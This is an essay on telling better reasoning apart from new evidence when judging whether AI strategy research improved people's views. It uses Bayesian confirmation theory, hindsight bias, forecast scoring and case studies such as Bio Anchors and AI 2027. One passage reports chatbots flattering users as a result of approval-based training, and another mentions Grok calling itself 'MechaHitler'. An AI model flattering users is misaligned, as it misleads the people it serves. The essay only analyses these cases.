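# Separating improved reasoning from revealed evidence in AI strategy

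## Why better views about AI do not show that strategy research worked

AI strategy research is work on how advanced artificial intelligence may develop, what risks it brings and what people should do about them. Academics, forecasters and policy analysts were already publishing such work in 2014, and AI systems have changed a great deal since then. Many people now hold views about AI that look better than the views common in 2014 or 2020. This does not show that the research worked, because people could have improved their views just by watching the systems improve, even if they never read a strategy paper.

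Suppose a linguistics lecturer doubted in 2014 that machines would soon hold a conversation. The programs she had tried lost track after two sentences, and she thought that following a conversation required an understanding of the world that nobody knew how to program. In 2026 she no longer doubts it, because she talks with a machine most working days. She changed her mind because she tried a chatbot and it worked, and she read no strategy research in between.

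*Revealed evidence* changed her mind, meaning facts about AI that became observable only after a given date, such as what a newly released model can do. *Improved reasoning* means drawing a better conclusion from the same evidence. It may come from a new argument, a corrected error, a better model of how AI develops, or less noise, as when a forecaster stops giving different answers to the same question on different days.

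People who speak of progress in thinking about AI often conflate three claims: that a view changed, that it improved, and that research improved it. Two dated statements of the view are enough to show that it changed. Showing that it improved requires a standard of accuracy, normally what later happened. Showing that research improved it requires a counterfactual estimate of what the same person would have believed without the research. The lecturer's view changed and improved, but not because of research.

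Her case does not count against research in general, because her question happened to be one that a product could settle. Chatting with a product would not settle whether AI companies will cut corners to beat each other, or whether a system that behaves well in a test behaves well elsewhere. Argument can matter more on questions like these, and we are less likely to find out soon who was right.

### Bayes' rule and the argument that teaches nothing

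Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should change a belief. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives, a person who becomes certain of some evidence E should adopt, as her new probability for any statement, the probability she earlier gave that statement on the supposition that E is true. Write this out for a hypothesis H and again for its negation, divide one line by the other, and the overall probability of E cancels. What remains is the odds form:

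P(H given E) / P(not-H given E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)]

The last factor is the *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable the observation is if H is true than if H is false.

Let H be the hypothesis that neural networks improve mainly with more computing power and data, so that machines will learn to converse without any new theory of language. Suppose the lecturer gave H a probability of 0.1 in 2014, or odds of 1 to 9. In 2020 a student shows her several coherent paragraphs by a language model whose makers had mainly increased computing power and data. She judges such paragraphs six times as probable if H is true as if it is false. Her odds become 6 to 9, a probability of 0.4.

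This calculation leaves no room for learning from an argument. Bayesian theorists require a rational person's probabilities to be *coherent*, which means that nobody can offer her a set of bets, each acceptable by her own probabilities, on which she loses whatever happens. Because a logical truth holds whatever happens, a person who doubts one can be offered such a set of bets. Coherence therefore seems to require certainty about every logical truth. An ideal Bayesian draws all the consequences of her evidence as soon as she has it, and since a new argument only draws out consequences, she should learn nothing from it. Taken literally, the theory implies that every improvement in views about AI since 2014 came from revealed evidence, and that strategy research could have contributed only by gathering facts.

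In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out a difficulty for Bayesian theory, now called the *problem of old evidence*. Scientists often argue for a new theory from facts that everyone already knew. In 1915 Einstein supported his new equations for gravity by showing that they explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had established more than half a century earlier. But a fact that one already knows has probability 1, whether one supposes the new theory is true or false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the fact does not change the odds that the theory is true. Yet Einstein's colleagues took Mercury's orbit as strong support for his theory, and physicists still do.

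### Learning a logical relation

In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), the philosopher Daniel Garber traced the problem to the assumption that a rational person knows all logical truths. One could say that Mercury's orbit supports Einstein's theory because it would have raised his confidence had he not already known of it. Garber was willing to accept some version of this as an account of why the orbit still counts as good evidence now, but it does not explain why Einstein's confidence rose in 1915. On Garber's account, it rose because Einstein learned that his equations implied the orbit he already knew about.

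To make room for this, Garber treated Bayesian theory as a hand-held calculator for one problem at a time rather than as a complete scientific robot. The user enters the hypothesis, the evidence and the sentence "the hypothesis implies the evidence". The calculator treats all three as sentences with no inner structure. Nothing in it settles whether the third sentence is true, so the user can coherently give that sentence a probability between 0 and 1. To make it count as an implication, Garber required that anyone certain of both the hypothesis and the implication also be certain of the evidence.

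Suppose now, contrary to the story so far, that the lecturer also reads an essay. She has known for years that in 2012 a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, with methods that were largely decades old and hardware that was much faster than before. She had never connected this with H. The essay points out that if ability grows mainly with computing power and data, then old methods should begin to win once the hardware is fast enough. (The link is looser than strict implication, but Garber allows other logical relations in its place.) A numerical example of his fits her case exactly. She is certain of the 2012 result, and before reading the essay she spreads her belief like this:

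| | H implies the 2012 result | H does not imply it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| H is false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The essay convinces her that the implication holds, so she discards the middle column. Her probability for H becomes 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, although no laboratory released anything that week. Kinney (2019), summarising Garber, writes that the new hypothesis gains support "despite the lack of new evidence".

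In odds form, the essay works as an observation would. She had thought the implication 75% probable if H was true and about 17% probable if H was false, a likelihood ratio of 4.5, which raises her odds from 2 to 3 up to 3 to 1. Over the whole period her odds rose by a factor of 27, with a factor of 6 from the student's demonstration and 4.5 from the essay. These factors are the same in either order, so long as neither alters the other. The gain in percentage points depends on the order, since the essay adds 35 points if she reads it after the demonstration and 23 if she reads it before. Anyone who divides credit in percentage points should therefore say which order they assumed.

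Garber proved that coherent beliefs can behave like the ones in the table, and this is the formal basis for treating reasoning as a separate source of improvement. He did not prove that they must, and a person with a different table could learn the same implication without changing her confidence in the theory. To confirm his account of a real case, he wrote, one would have to show that the scientist was at first uncertain of the implication, that the implication favoured the theory given the scientist's own prior beliefs, and that discovering it actually raised his confidence. Garber had only an intuition that the famous cases would meet these conditions. A claim that strategy research improved somebody's view of AI has to meet them too, and it fails the first if that person already saw the point before reading the research.

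Garber noted an exception for hypotheses built to account for a known fact. Fitting that fact adds nothing to such a hypothesis's credibility, because the fact already went into its initial probability. For example, the success of language models does not support a theory of AI progress designed in 2024 to explain that success.

Philosophers still disagree about this. Glymour accepted that discovering a connection between theory and evidence is what matters, but thought degrees of belief the least interesting part of the story. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with exposing flaws in Garber's arguments. Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, observe that no solution is definitive, and offer one in which a hypothesis gains support when people grow more confident that it is the only way to account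 for the known facts. That would widen what research can do, since an essay that eliminated the rival explanations of the 2012 result would also count. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) dissents most sharply. It holds that Glymour misunderstood Bayesian analysis and that there was never a problem, because Mercury's orbit, properly analysed, supports Einstein's theory considerably, whatever the age of the evidence. This may well be right about the strength of the evidence, but someone still had to work out what the equations implied for Mercury, and until then nobody could use the orbit to support them. *The Problem of Old Evidence* reports a similar suggestion by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey that, given Garber's solution, the difficulty should be renamed "the problem of new explanation".

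*Logical Induction* (2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and revises them as it computes. It gets better at finding patterns in data it has already processed, which solves the problem of old evidence in what the paper calls a weak sense. The algorithm finds its "theories" by brute force, trying every reasonably fast method of pattern detection, so it sheds little light on how a person thinks of a good argument. Still, it is a precise model of how conclusions can improve through further work on existing data.

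### Leaders who learn and governments that change

Political scientists faced a similar question when they asked whether leaders learn from history. In *Learning and foreign policy*, Levy (1994) reviewed that research and distinguished learning, in which experience changes what a leader believes, from what he called structural adjustment, in which a government responds to new circumstances without any new idea about how the world works. He also observed that Bayesian updating looks more like structural adjustment than learning, because the new probability follows directly from the stimulus and the person's thinking has no independent effect. That description fits the lecturer's response to the chatbot fairly well, but not her response to the essay.

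Learning in Levy's sense need not be an improvement. He counted incorrect learning as an important source of policy change, and he thought lessons from the past often influence policy far more than ordinary rules of evidence would justify. American and British leaders invoked the lessons of Munich over Korea, Suez, Cuba, Vietnam and the Persian Gulf. Other writers count a change as learning only if it is an improvement. In a chapter on learning in Soviet and US foreign policy, Tetlock counted five uses of the word, including one about belief systems and one about efficiency, and he found some uses in the field incompatible. The claim that "the field has learned a lot about AI since 2014" is ambiguous in the same way, since it could mean that beliefs changed or that they became more accurate.

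Policy can also change because different people make it. Spiegel, in a chapter on US policy toward the Arab-Israeli dispute, found that governments rarely learn, and do so mainly through changes of personnel. The Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan shows how hard it is to separate the effect of new personnel from that of individual learning, because two accounts that weigh them differently both fit the change of policy. Sarah Mendelson, whom Levy cites, argues that Yuri Andropov had already concluded that the army had to leave but saw no political way to do it. The decision came later, after Mikhail Gorbachev had replaced many officials and given influence to the experts who favoured withdrawal. Janice Gross Stein, whom Levy also cites, puts more weight on Gorbachev's own learning by trial and error.

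*Turnover* can do the same to a research field. Suppose that in 2014 a field has 100 members, of whom 20 take the risks of advanced AI seriously. By 2026 all the original members remain and none has changed their mind, but 300 newcomers have joined, of whom 240 take the risks seriously. The share has risen from 20% to 65%. Either research or a chatbot may have attracted the newcomers. In both cases, a survey that reports only the two shares would not show that the original members' views stayed the same.

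Fashion is another rival cause. Levy's notes reproduce James March and Johan Olsen's list of six theories of organizational change, which includes imitation alongside rational problem solving and learning from experience. Copying a well-informed colleague is often sensible, but if fifty people take a view from one person, their agreement adds nothing to what she knew. To decide whether an argument or an observation produced the view, one has to trace it back to her. Levy also warns that political leaders can select experts who agree with them to legitimate preferences they already had, so a minister may cite a strategy paper that had no influence on the minister's views.

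A view can also appear to change because the question has changed. In 2014 the lecturer may have taken "hold a conversation" to mean talking for an hour with a sceptical linguist who was trying to catch the machine out. In 2026 she may take it to mean giving useful answers to her questions. If so, part of her new confidence comes from answering an easier question rather than from new evidence or better reasoning.

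### Where research and evidence mix

Even after removing these other causes, we cannot cleanly divide the rest of an improvement between reasoning and evidence, because each partly produces the other.

Some strategy research produces evidence. Suppose a group collects published results on language models and plots their prediction errors against the computing power used to train them. The errors fall along a smooth curve, which people can extend to larger models. This scaling trend is a fact about AI, and a person who changes her mind on seeing it is responding to evidence, as the lecturer did. Yet the public has this fact only because somebody thought it worth measuring. Still, it would be too generous to credit the group with every later belief that rests on the curve, because companies planning expensive training runs need the same curve and would soon have drawn it themselves.

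A workable rule is to credit research with a measurement only for the time by which it brought the measurement forward. Suppose a group published a curve in January 2019 that companies would otherwise have published in January 2021. The group gave its readers two years of better-informed belief. It gets no credit for people knowing about the curve in 2026, because they would have known by then anyway. Anything people did because of the curve during those two years is counted separately, and may be worth more than the belief. The alternative date is when the relevant readers would have seen the result, so a curve that a company keeps private doesn't count as available to a legislator. Nobody can observe this date, so the estimate should be a range. If one year and three years seem equally likely, the expected credit is two years, and the range should be reported with it.

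New evidence can lead people back to old arguments. Suppose an essay from 2014 argues that a machine trained to win human approval will learn to flatter. Its few readers find it clever but forget it. Years later, chatbots begin to flatter their users, the essay circulates again, and thousands of readers accept its further conclusion that approval is a poor training target. Every step of the argument was already available in 2014. Levy points to the *availability heuristic*, judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and to paradigm shifts that make some phenomena more salient. Either could explain why more readers accept the same argument years later.

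The separate likelihood ratios from the lecturer's example are no use here. Neither the essay nor the flattery deserves all the credit, because the essay alone had failed to change readers' minds for years, and the flattery alone might only have annoyed them. They needed the argument to get from a flattering chatbot to a claim about training. The rule for such cases is to report a joint contribution of research and evidence as a separate item, without splitting it. The exception is a reader who can show that she accepted the argument before the flattery appeared, since the essay persuaded her on its own. For everyone else, a four-way grid of old and new reasoning with old and new evidence is a way to ask how far the argument would have moved them without the evidence, and the evidence without the argument.

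## Stating the claim and scoring old views against new ones

Nobody can test the claim that "the field understands AI better than it did", because it doesn't specify whose understanding has improved or what counts as better. A testable version specifies the people, the question, the two dates and the standard. Suppose sixty people who published on AI strategy in 2020 gave probabilities in January 2021 that forty events would happen by the end of 2027, and the same sixty answered the same questions in January 2026. The claim is that their second answers will prove more accurate, which could turn out to be false. Using the same people rules out turnover as the cause of any improvement, and keeping the same wording ensures that nobody seems to improve by answering an easier question, as the linguistics lecturer may have done.

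Mixing up different groups' forecasts can change the apparent shift in views by years. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, reports that expert medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that does most intellectual work as well as people) moved from about 2060 to about 2033 in six years. A median here is the year by which forecasters think AGI is as likely as not. But in the post's table, 2033 is the median of the forecasting website Metaculus, while AI researchers in a large survey have a median of 2040. If the 2060 figure came from researchers, 7 of the 27 years are due to switching groups.

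### Why memory will not do

Asking people for their old views is easy but unreliable, because knowing what happened changes their answers. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in experiments published in 1975. Students read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group wasn't told how the war ended, and on average gave a British victory 34% and a Gurkha victory 21%. Four other groups read the same account, each with a different outcome added as the true one. Students told that the British won thought the account had made a British victory 57% likely, and students told that the Gurkhas won thought it had made a Gurkha victory 38% likely. The endings were incompatible, so the higher estimates cannot all have come from a better understanding of the account. In a further experiment, Fischhoff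 asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the effect remained.

Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also tested memory directly. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the probabilities of possible results, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. The researchers later asked them, without warning, to recall their estimates. After about two weeks, roughly two-thirds of the students overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. After three to six months, more than four in five did. This is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think an outcome was more foreseeable than it was.

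Hindsight bias distorts a study of views about AI in two ways. Suppose that in 2014 the lecturer gave a 10% probability to machines that could converse, and she now remembers giving 30%. Her old view then looks better than it was, and she underestimates how much she has improved. She also judges other people's old views too harshly, because the evidence from 2014 now seems to her to have pointed clearly to chatbots, and anyone who didn't predict them looks careless.

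The remedy is a dated record of each view that includes the exact words, the speaker, the speaker's definition of the event, and any probability. Reports, survey responses, forecasting sites and archived posts can all supply entries. Essays about a change of mind also help if they were written soon after the change. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) listed the risks of advanced AI first. The essay is good evidence of what he thought in 2016, but its account of his earlier views is a recollection.

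### What did Open Philanthropy believe?

Even people who were present can disagree about the starting view. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2025), who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, publicly asked for corrections to his account of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. He argued that the funder and the effective altruism movement around it, especially the movement's Oxford wing, had expected AGI too late and underestimated its danger, and that these beliefs controlled funding. He took as typical a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, with a median about thirty years away, and a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk at about 5%. He recalled staff telling him in person that the two were representative.

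He also said in advance that he would change his mind if he saw proof that, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people with shorter timelines or a higher estimate of the risk had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. Evidence that Open Philanthropy tolerated internal dissent would not change his mind, nor would public statements conceding a 10% chance of AGI by 2036.

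Yudkowsky got some support for his account of the beliefs themselves. In the LessWrong replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a researcher who had worked at an institute funded by Open Philanthropy agreed that, if one had to ascribe beliefs to the organisation around 2020, they would be a median of about thirty years until AI arrives and about a 10% chance of ruin. But the researcher doubted that these beliefs had much effect on technical grants, because people usually prefer to act on scenarios where AI comes early, which are easier to influence. Another commenter disagreed more strongly, saying that many staff thought the risk was above 10% and the median under thirty years, and that most of the AI safety money was aimed at more urgent scenarios than the ones Yudkowsky described. The commenter cited a 2016 post by Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw this work. In it, Karnofsky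 said his belief that AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036 was important to giving the cause such high priority. Yudkowsky held to his criticism, replying that a funder who tells applicants that AI is probably far off and won't kill everyone tends to get papers that do more harm than good.

The charge against Oxford is the weakest because someone there had kept a written record. Replying to Yudkowsky on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Toby Ord reported a 2017 exercise in which staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute drew their probability curves for AGI without seeing one another's. The medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value is 2034, which was also Ord's own median. A day earlier, his colleague William MacAskill had given Ord's 2017 median as fifteen years, which would be 2032. This small error shows why it is worth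 checking the curves themselves. However, the curves do not meet Yudkowsky's test, because they don't show that these people controlled any money.

Publication dates can also make an older view look like a reaction to new evidence. Two months after ChatGPT came out, Open Philanthropy published a report by Tom Davidson that pointed to shorter timelines, but someone who did the engineering for it said the basic model had been in a spreadsheet since at least December 2021. Other views were never published. One person described a private talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. A reader wished that people in that position would publish a *hash* of their belief, a string of characters computed from its text. If they later release the text, anyone can recompute the string and check that the text has not changed.

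Karnofsky's own view is easier to pin down than his organisation's because he gave a dated forecast. In *AI Timelines*, he put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. By late 2025, he thought it more than 50% likely to arrive by about 2031. He accepted that this might make his old timelines "bad", depending on how foreseeable the change was, but said he knew of very few people who had made comparably specific forecasts that now look more correct. He also distinguished good predictions from good decisions, since a funder can choose grants that do well across many possible dates without working hard to identify the most likely one.

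The two sides are partly arguing about different things. "What Open Philanthropy believed" could mean what its reports concluded, what its staff thought, or what one would infer from its grants. The grants are poor evidence of belief because a funder that thinks AI is probably far off may still spend money in case it is near. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy denies that a single institutional view exists and dates his own view of superintelligence to 2010. His account is also a recollection, as are most of the replies on both sides, and all of them were written after ChatGPT came out. The usable starting points for measuring change are dated forecasts by named people, such as Karnofsky and Ord.

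A commenter called titotal objected that nobody yet knows whether the old timelines were bad, since neither AGI nor the catastrophe has happened. Matthew Barnett added that Cotra had forecast AI that speeds up world economic growth tenfold, and that a median around 2050 for this event still seems reasonable to him. One reader inferred from a half-serious bet and a tweet that Yudkowsky's median was between 2028 and 2030. Yudkowsky replied that he had told Cotra neither of them knew, but that if she insisted on a direction, her timelines were too long. He may well have been right, but his answer can't be scored against her forecast because it doesn't include a number.

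### Scoring a probability

Yudkowsky did give a number on a narrower question, the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. According to the same thread, he put it at 16%, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put it at 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Christiano's score is (0.08 − 1)² = 0.85 and Yudkowsky's is (0.16 − 1)² = 0.71. Lower scores are better, and a person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. A forecaster's score over many questions is the average of the individual scores.

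The *logarithmic score* depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. In the version where lower is better, it is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability, measured in bits. Christiano's score is −log₂(0.08) = 3.64 bits and Yudkowsky's is −log₂(0.16) = 2.64 bits. Both men thought the event unlikely, but Yudkowsky gave it twice the probability, so his score is one bit lower. If we treat the two forecasters as rival hypotheses, that one bit corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour, which is weak evidence about who forecasts better.

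Under both scores, a forecaster expects to do best by stating the probability she believes. If she believes 70% and says so, she expects a Brier score of 0.21, but if she says 90% to sound decisive, she expects 0.25. The scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. Someone who had given the gold medal 0.1% would have a Brier score of 1.00, not much worse than Christiano's 0.85, but a logarithmic score of about 10 bits. Someone who had given it zero would have an infinite logarithmic score, which no later forecasts could offset. The logarithmic score is better for rare disasters, because the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters a great deal there but barely affects the Brier score.

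### When the questions get easier

A forecaster's average Brier score depends heavily on the questions, so the difference between her averages for 2020 and 2026 is not a reliable measure of progress. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) makes ten forecasts about what AI would do by the end of the year, in game play, logistics, video, game design and mathematics. Each area has one task with a probability of about 80% and a harder one with a probability of about 20%. Even if all ten probabilities were exactly right, the expected Brier score would be 0.16, because one in five of the "80%" tasks should fail and one in five of the "20%" tasks should succeed. With tasks at 95% and 5%, the expected score would be below 0.05. A forecaster who moved from the first list to the second would cut her expected score by more than two-thirds without having learned anything.

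The remedy is to use a fixed set of questions that resolve after both dates, as in the example of the sixty researchers, so that the old and new answers are scored against the same outcomes. The difference between the scores measures how much the answers improved. It doesn't show why they improved, because by 2026 the sixty had seen five more years of AI development as well as five more years of research.

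Some of the events on the list will have happened before the second date, so they can't test the new view's forecasts. They still test the old view, and dropping them would make an old view that predicted slow progress look more accurate than it was. Suppose the old view gave each of the forty events a 10% chance. Ten had happened by January 2026, five more happen by the end of 2027, and twenty-five do not happen. The old view's Brier score is 0.31 on all forty questions but 0.14 on the thirty that were still open in January 2026, because dropping the early events removes most of its errors. The early events therefore belong on a separate line of the results, where the old view keeps its bad score and the new view gets no credit for events that had already happened.

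### Questions that have not resolved

No fixed question set can yet settle when AGI will arrive or whether it will be a catastrophe. People use several substitutes.

The most common approach is to score forecasts on near-term questions. The State of AI Report publishes predictions each year, never edits the wording and grades them itself a year later. Of ten forecasts from 2025, it counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so its hit rate is 20%, or 70% if partial hits count. The report advises treating partial hits with suspicion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that the AI Digest ran on such questions, partly to track whether the world is heading for a surge in AI capabilities driven by automated research.

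Near-term scores do little to distinguish between people who agree about next year but disagree about 2040. A single view can also score well on one near-term question and badly on another. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed his own article of March 2025. He had said that four drivers of progress would keep working through 2028, and so far they have, but his numbers for the end of 2026 were too low. Similarly, one reply to Yudkowsky credited Cotra's report with predicting billion-dollar training runs by 2025, but the report's median could still be wrong.

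We can test forecasts for internal consistency without knowing any outcomes. If the lecturer thinks AGI by 2040 is 50% likely and that, if it comes by then, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, she should give the combination 10%. If she says 3% when asked directly, at least one of her numbers is wrong. Removing such errors improves her reasoning, and we can observe that improvement today. But a person who gives AGI a probability of zero for every year until 2100 is also consistent. Carlsmith reached his 5% estimate by multiplying the probabilities of several stages, and Yudkowsky objects to the probabilities he used. In what Yudkowsky calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*, people set the probability of each stage too low because they do not fully imagine the earlier stages having happened, so the product is far too low. Six stages at 60% each give 5%, and six at 80% give 26%. Both calculations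 are consistent, so we cannot use consistency to judge which is nearer the truth.

Some people judge an old forecast by whether later forecasters have moved towards it, and the scorecard on Aschenbrenner's essay counts such movement in his favour. This is some evidence for the forecast, since later forecasters know more. But they may have read the essay, in which case their agreement partly reflects its influence.

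### Grading AI 2027

A scenario offers more to grade than a single date because it makes many predictions along the way. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. Their scenario runs from clumsy AI assistants in mid-2025 to superintelligence at the end of 2027. In February 2026, two of them graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They gave each quantitative prediction a "pace of progress". For example, if the scenario has a measure rising steadily from 40 to 80 over some period and it actually rises to 60, the pace is 0.5. They combined the results and concluded that progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they added a note that a preliminary analysis of newer data put the figure at about 75%.

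This changes the implied dates considerably. In the scenario, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes all of 2027, beginning 21 months after publication and ending 33 months after. At 65% of the pace, those intervals become about 32 and 51 months, which gives the range Lifland and Kokotajlo reported, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, they become 28 and 44 months, or August 2027 to December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo also adjusted for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and the number of researchers, which on the February figure moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

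The result depends a good deal on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen quantitative predictions concerned computing power, which Lifland and Kokotajlo thought was too many because they were mainly uncertain about what AI could do with a given amount of it. They therefore averaged within categories first and then across them, which gave between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Their reason is sensible, but the choice of average affects the result at least as much as the new data that arrived between February and July.

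The graders also had to choose a starting point for measuring progress. The scenario includes estimates of how much AI speeds up the work of AI researchers. One of the graders, writing for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, explained that their estimate for early 2025 had been too high, because they published before a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Their estimate for late 2025 was about what they had originally believed for early 2025. Suppose they had put the speed-up at 10% in early 2025 and predicted 20% by the end of the year, and now think it went from nothing to 10%. The pace of progress is zero if measured from the old starting estimate, but it matches the prediction if measured from the corrected one, because the speed-up grew by ten points. The graders used the old estimate, which the same grader said arguably makes the grade too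 harsh. The scenario's error was mostly about the situation when it was published, and much less about the speed of change.

The graders judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, but this is weaker evidence. They admitted that a long passage on how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when they published it. They had predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and found a gap of two months at most. They had also predicted no more public incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, except where users provoked them. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had asked it, and the graders could not decide whether that counted against the prediction. An outside grader would have had the same difficulty, but less reason to be lenient.

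The grade also does not score anyone's timeline. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were later. A pace of 75% would therefore fit some of their forecasts better than it fits their story. Scoring those forecasts would require the probabilities they gave at the time and a resolved outcome.

By November 2026 AI progress looked slower than the scenario on average, but faster on one measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that, if METR is right, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. The findings are compatible because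 the July figure covers a basket of measures, while the November figure covers only the quantity on which the scenario's later events depend most. That quantity is also much harder to measure. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and the five-month lead depends on the true speed-up within that range.

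## Sorting the stated reasons for a change of mind

A score shows whether a forecaster's view improved, but not why. The most direct way to find out why is to look at the reasons the forecaster gave. In the *ledger method*, an analyst lists every reason given for the change, including any that pushed the other way. The analyst then labels each one as new evidence, new reasoning, the correction of an old error, or a mixture, and estimates how far it moved the forecast.

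Correcting an old error is a kind of improved reasoning, but it gets a separate label because a forecaster can fix a wrong number without a new idea about AI.

The natural unit for the weights is the logarithm of the odds. A demonstration multiplied the linguistics lecturer's odds by 6 and an essay multiplied them by 4.5, for a combined factor of 27. When factors multiply, their logarithms add. In base 2, where one bit means a doubling of the odds, the demonstration contributed 2.6 bits and the essay 2.2, for a total of 4.8. The demonstration therefore gets 54% of the credit and the essay 46%, whichever came first, whereas a split in percentage points would depend on the order.

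The bits add up to the total change only if each entry records what a reason added to those already entered. Suppose the lecturer had read two essays that made the same point, and that either one alone would have moved her by 2.2 bits. Together they would still have moved her by 2.2 bits, but a ledger that gave each essay its full weight would show 4.4.

### The Bio Anchors model

Ajeya Cotra's change of mind between 2020 and 2022 is the best test case for the method, because she published a detailed model, dated probabilities and a long list of reasons. Her 2020 model, known as Bio Anchors, forecast when somebody could first afford to train *transformative AI* in one large training run. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra thought AGI might well come from many interacting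 projects instead, but she found the single run a useful central case.

She first estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). She based the AI model's size on estimates of how much computation a human brain does, then used published results on how neural networks improve with scale to estimate how many training examples a model of that size would need. She multiplied by the *effective horizon length*, roughly how long the model has to work on each example before it learns anything from it. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but could be hours for a task like mastering a new video game. Nobody knew the right values, so she spread her probability over six "anchors", whose estimates differ by many factors of ten. She also left a 20% chance that 2020 techniques would not produce transformative AI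 with any amount of computation short of the astronomical.

She then estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP of computation in 2020 and that this amount would double every two and a half years. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and about $100 billion in 2040. After that, growth in spending would slow, and a run would never cost more than 1% of the largest country's GDP. Finally, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor.

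At one doubling every two and a half years, the computation a dollar buys doubles eight times between 2020 and 2040, so a dollar in 2040 buys 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 256 times as much as in 2020. A budget of $100 billion then buys 2.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If the computation needed also halves every two and a half years, a company in 2040 could use that budget to train a system that would have needed 256 times as much computation in 2020, or about 7 × 10³² FLOP. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by 2040 is the share of Cotra's original distribution that lies below that figure. Her best-guess inputs gave 46% by 2050, and her own median was 2050.

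The output depends heavily on the inputs. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, replaced Cotra's figures for price, spending and algorithms with the median forecasts of *superforecasters*, people selected for excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The model's median moved from 2050 to about 2090. In a comment on *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, a reader reported that changing only the distribution of computation needed in 2020, to one he found reasonable, brought it forward to about 2030. He called this the most subjective input as well as the most important one. A new argument about what transformative AI requires can therefore move the forecast more than years of data on chip prices. (By 2026, as Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* put it, the model's assumptions had held up much better than its date.)

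### Cotra's reasons, one by one

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and by 2050 from 50% to 60%. She listed seven reasons for expecting it sooner, roughly in order of importance. The labels given to those reasons in this section are not hers.

| Reason, in her order | Label |
|---|---|
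| Automating AI research would be enough to transform the world | New reasoning |
| The first transformative systems may not need to learn new skills efficiently | New reasoning |
| Simply scaling up a language model deserves its own anchor | New reasoning |
| Progress in chips and software depends on investment, which AI can attract | New reasoning |
| AI systems kept improving with scale | New evidence |
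| Progress on some benchmarks was faster than forecasters had predicted | New evidence |
| A dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed | Mixed |

In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost anything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon build others that could do the rest. If human researchers were ten years away from building an AI scientist, AI developers that sped up their field tenfold would cut that to one year. The AI developers would then precede the AI scientist by only a year, so even if she had switched to an easier question, as the lecturer may have done with "hold a conversation", the switch could explain only a small part of a ten-year change.

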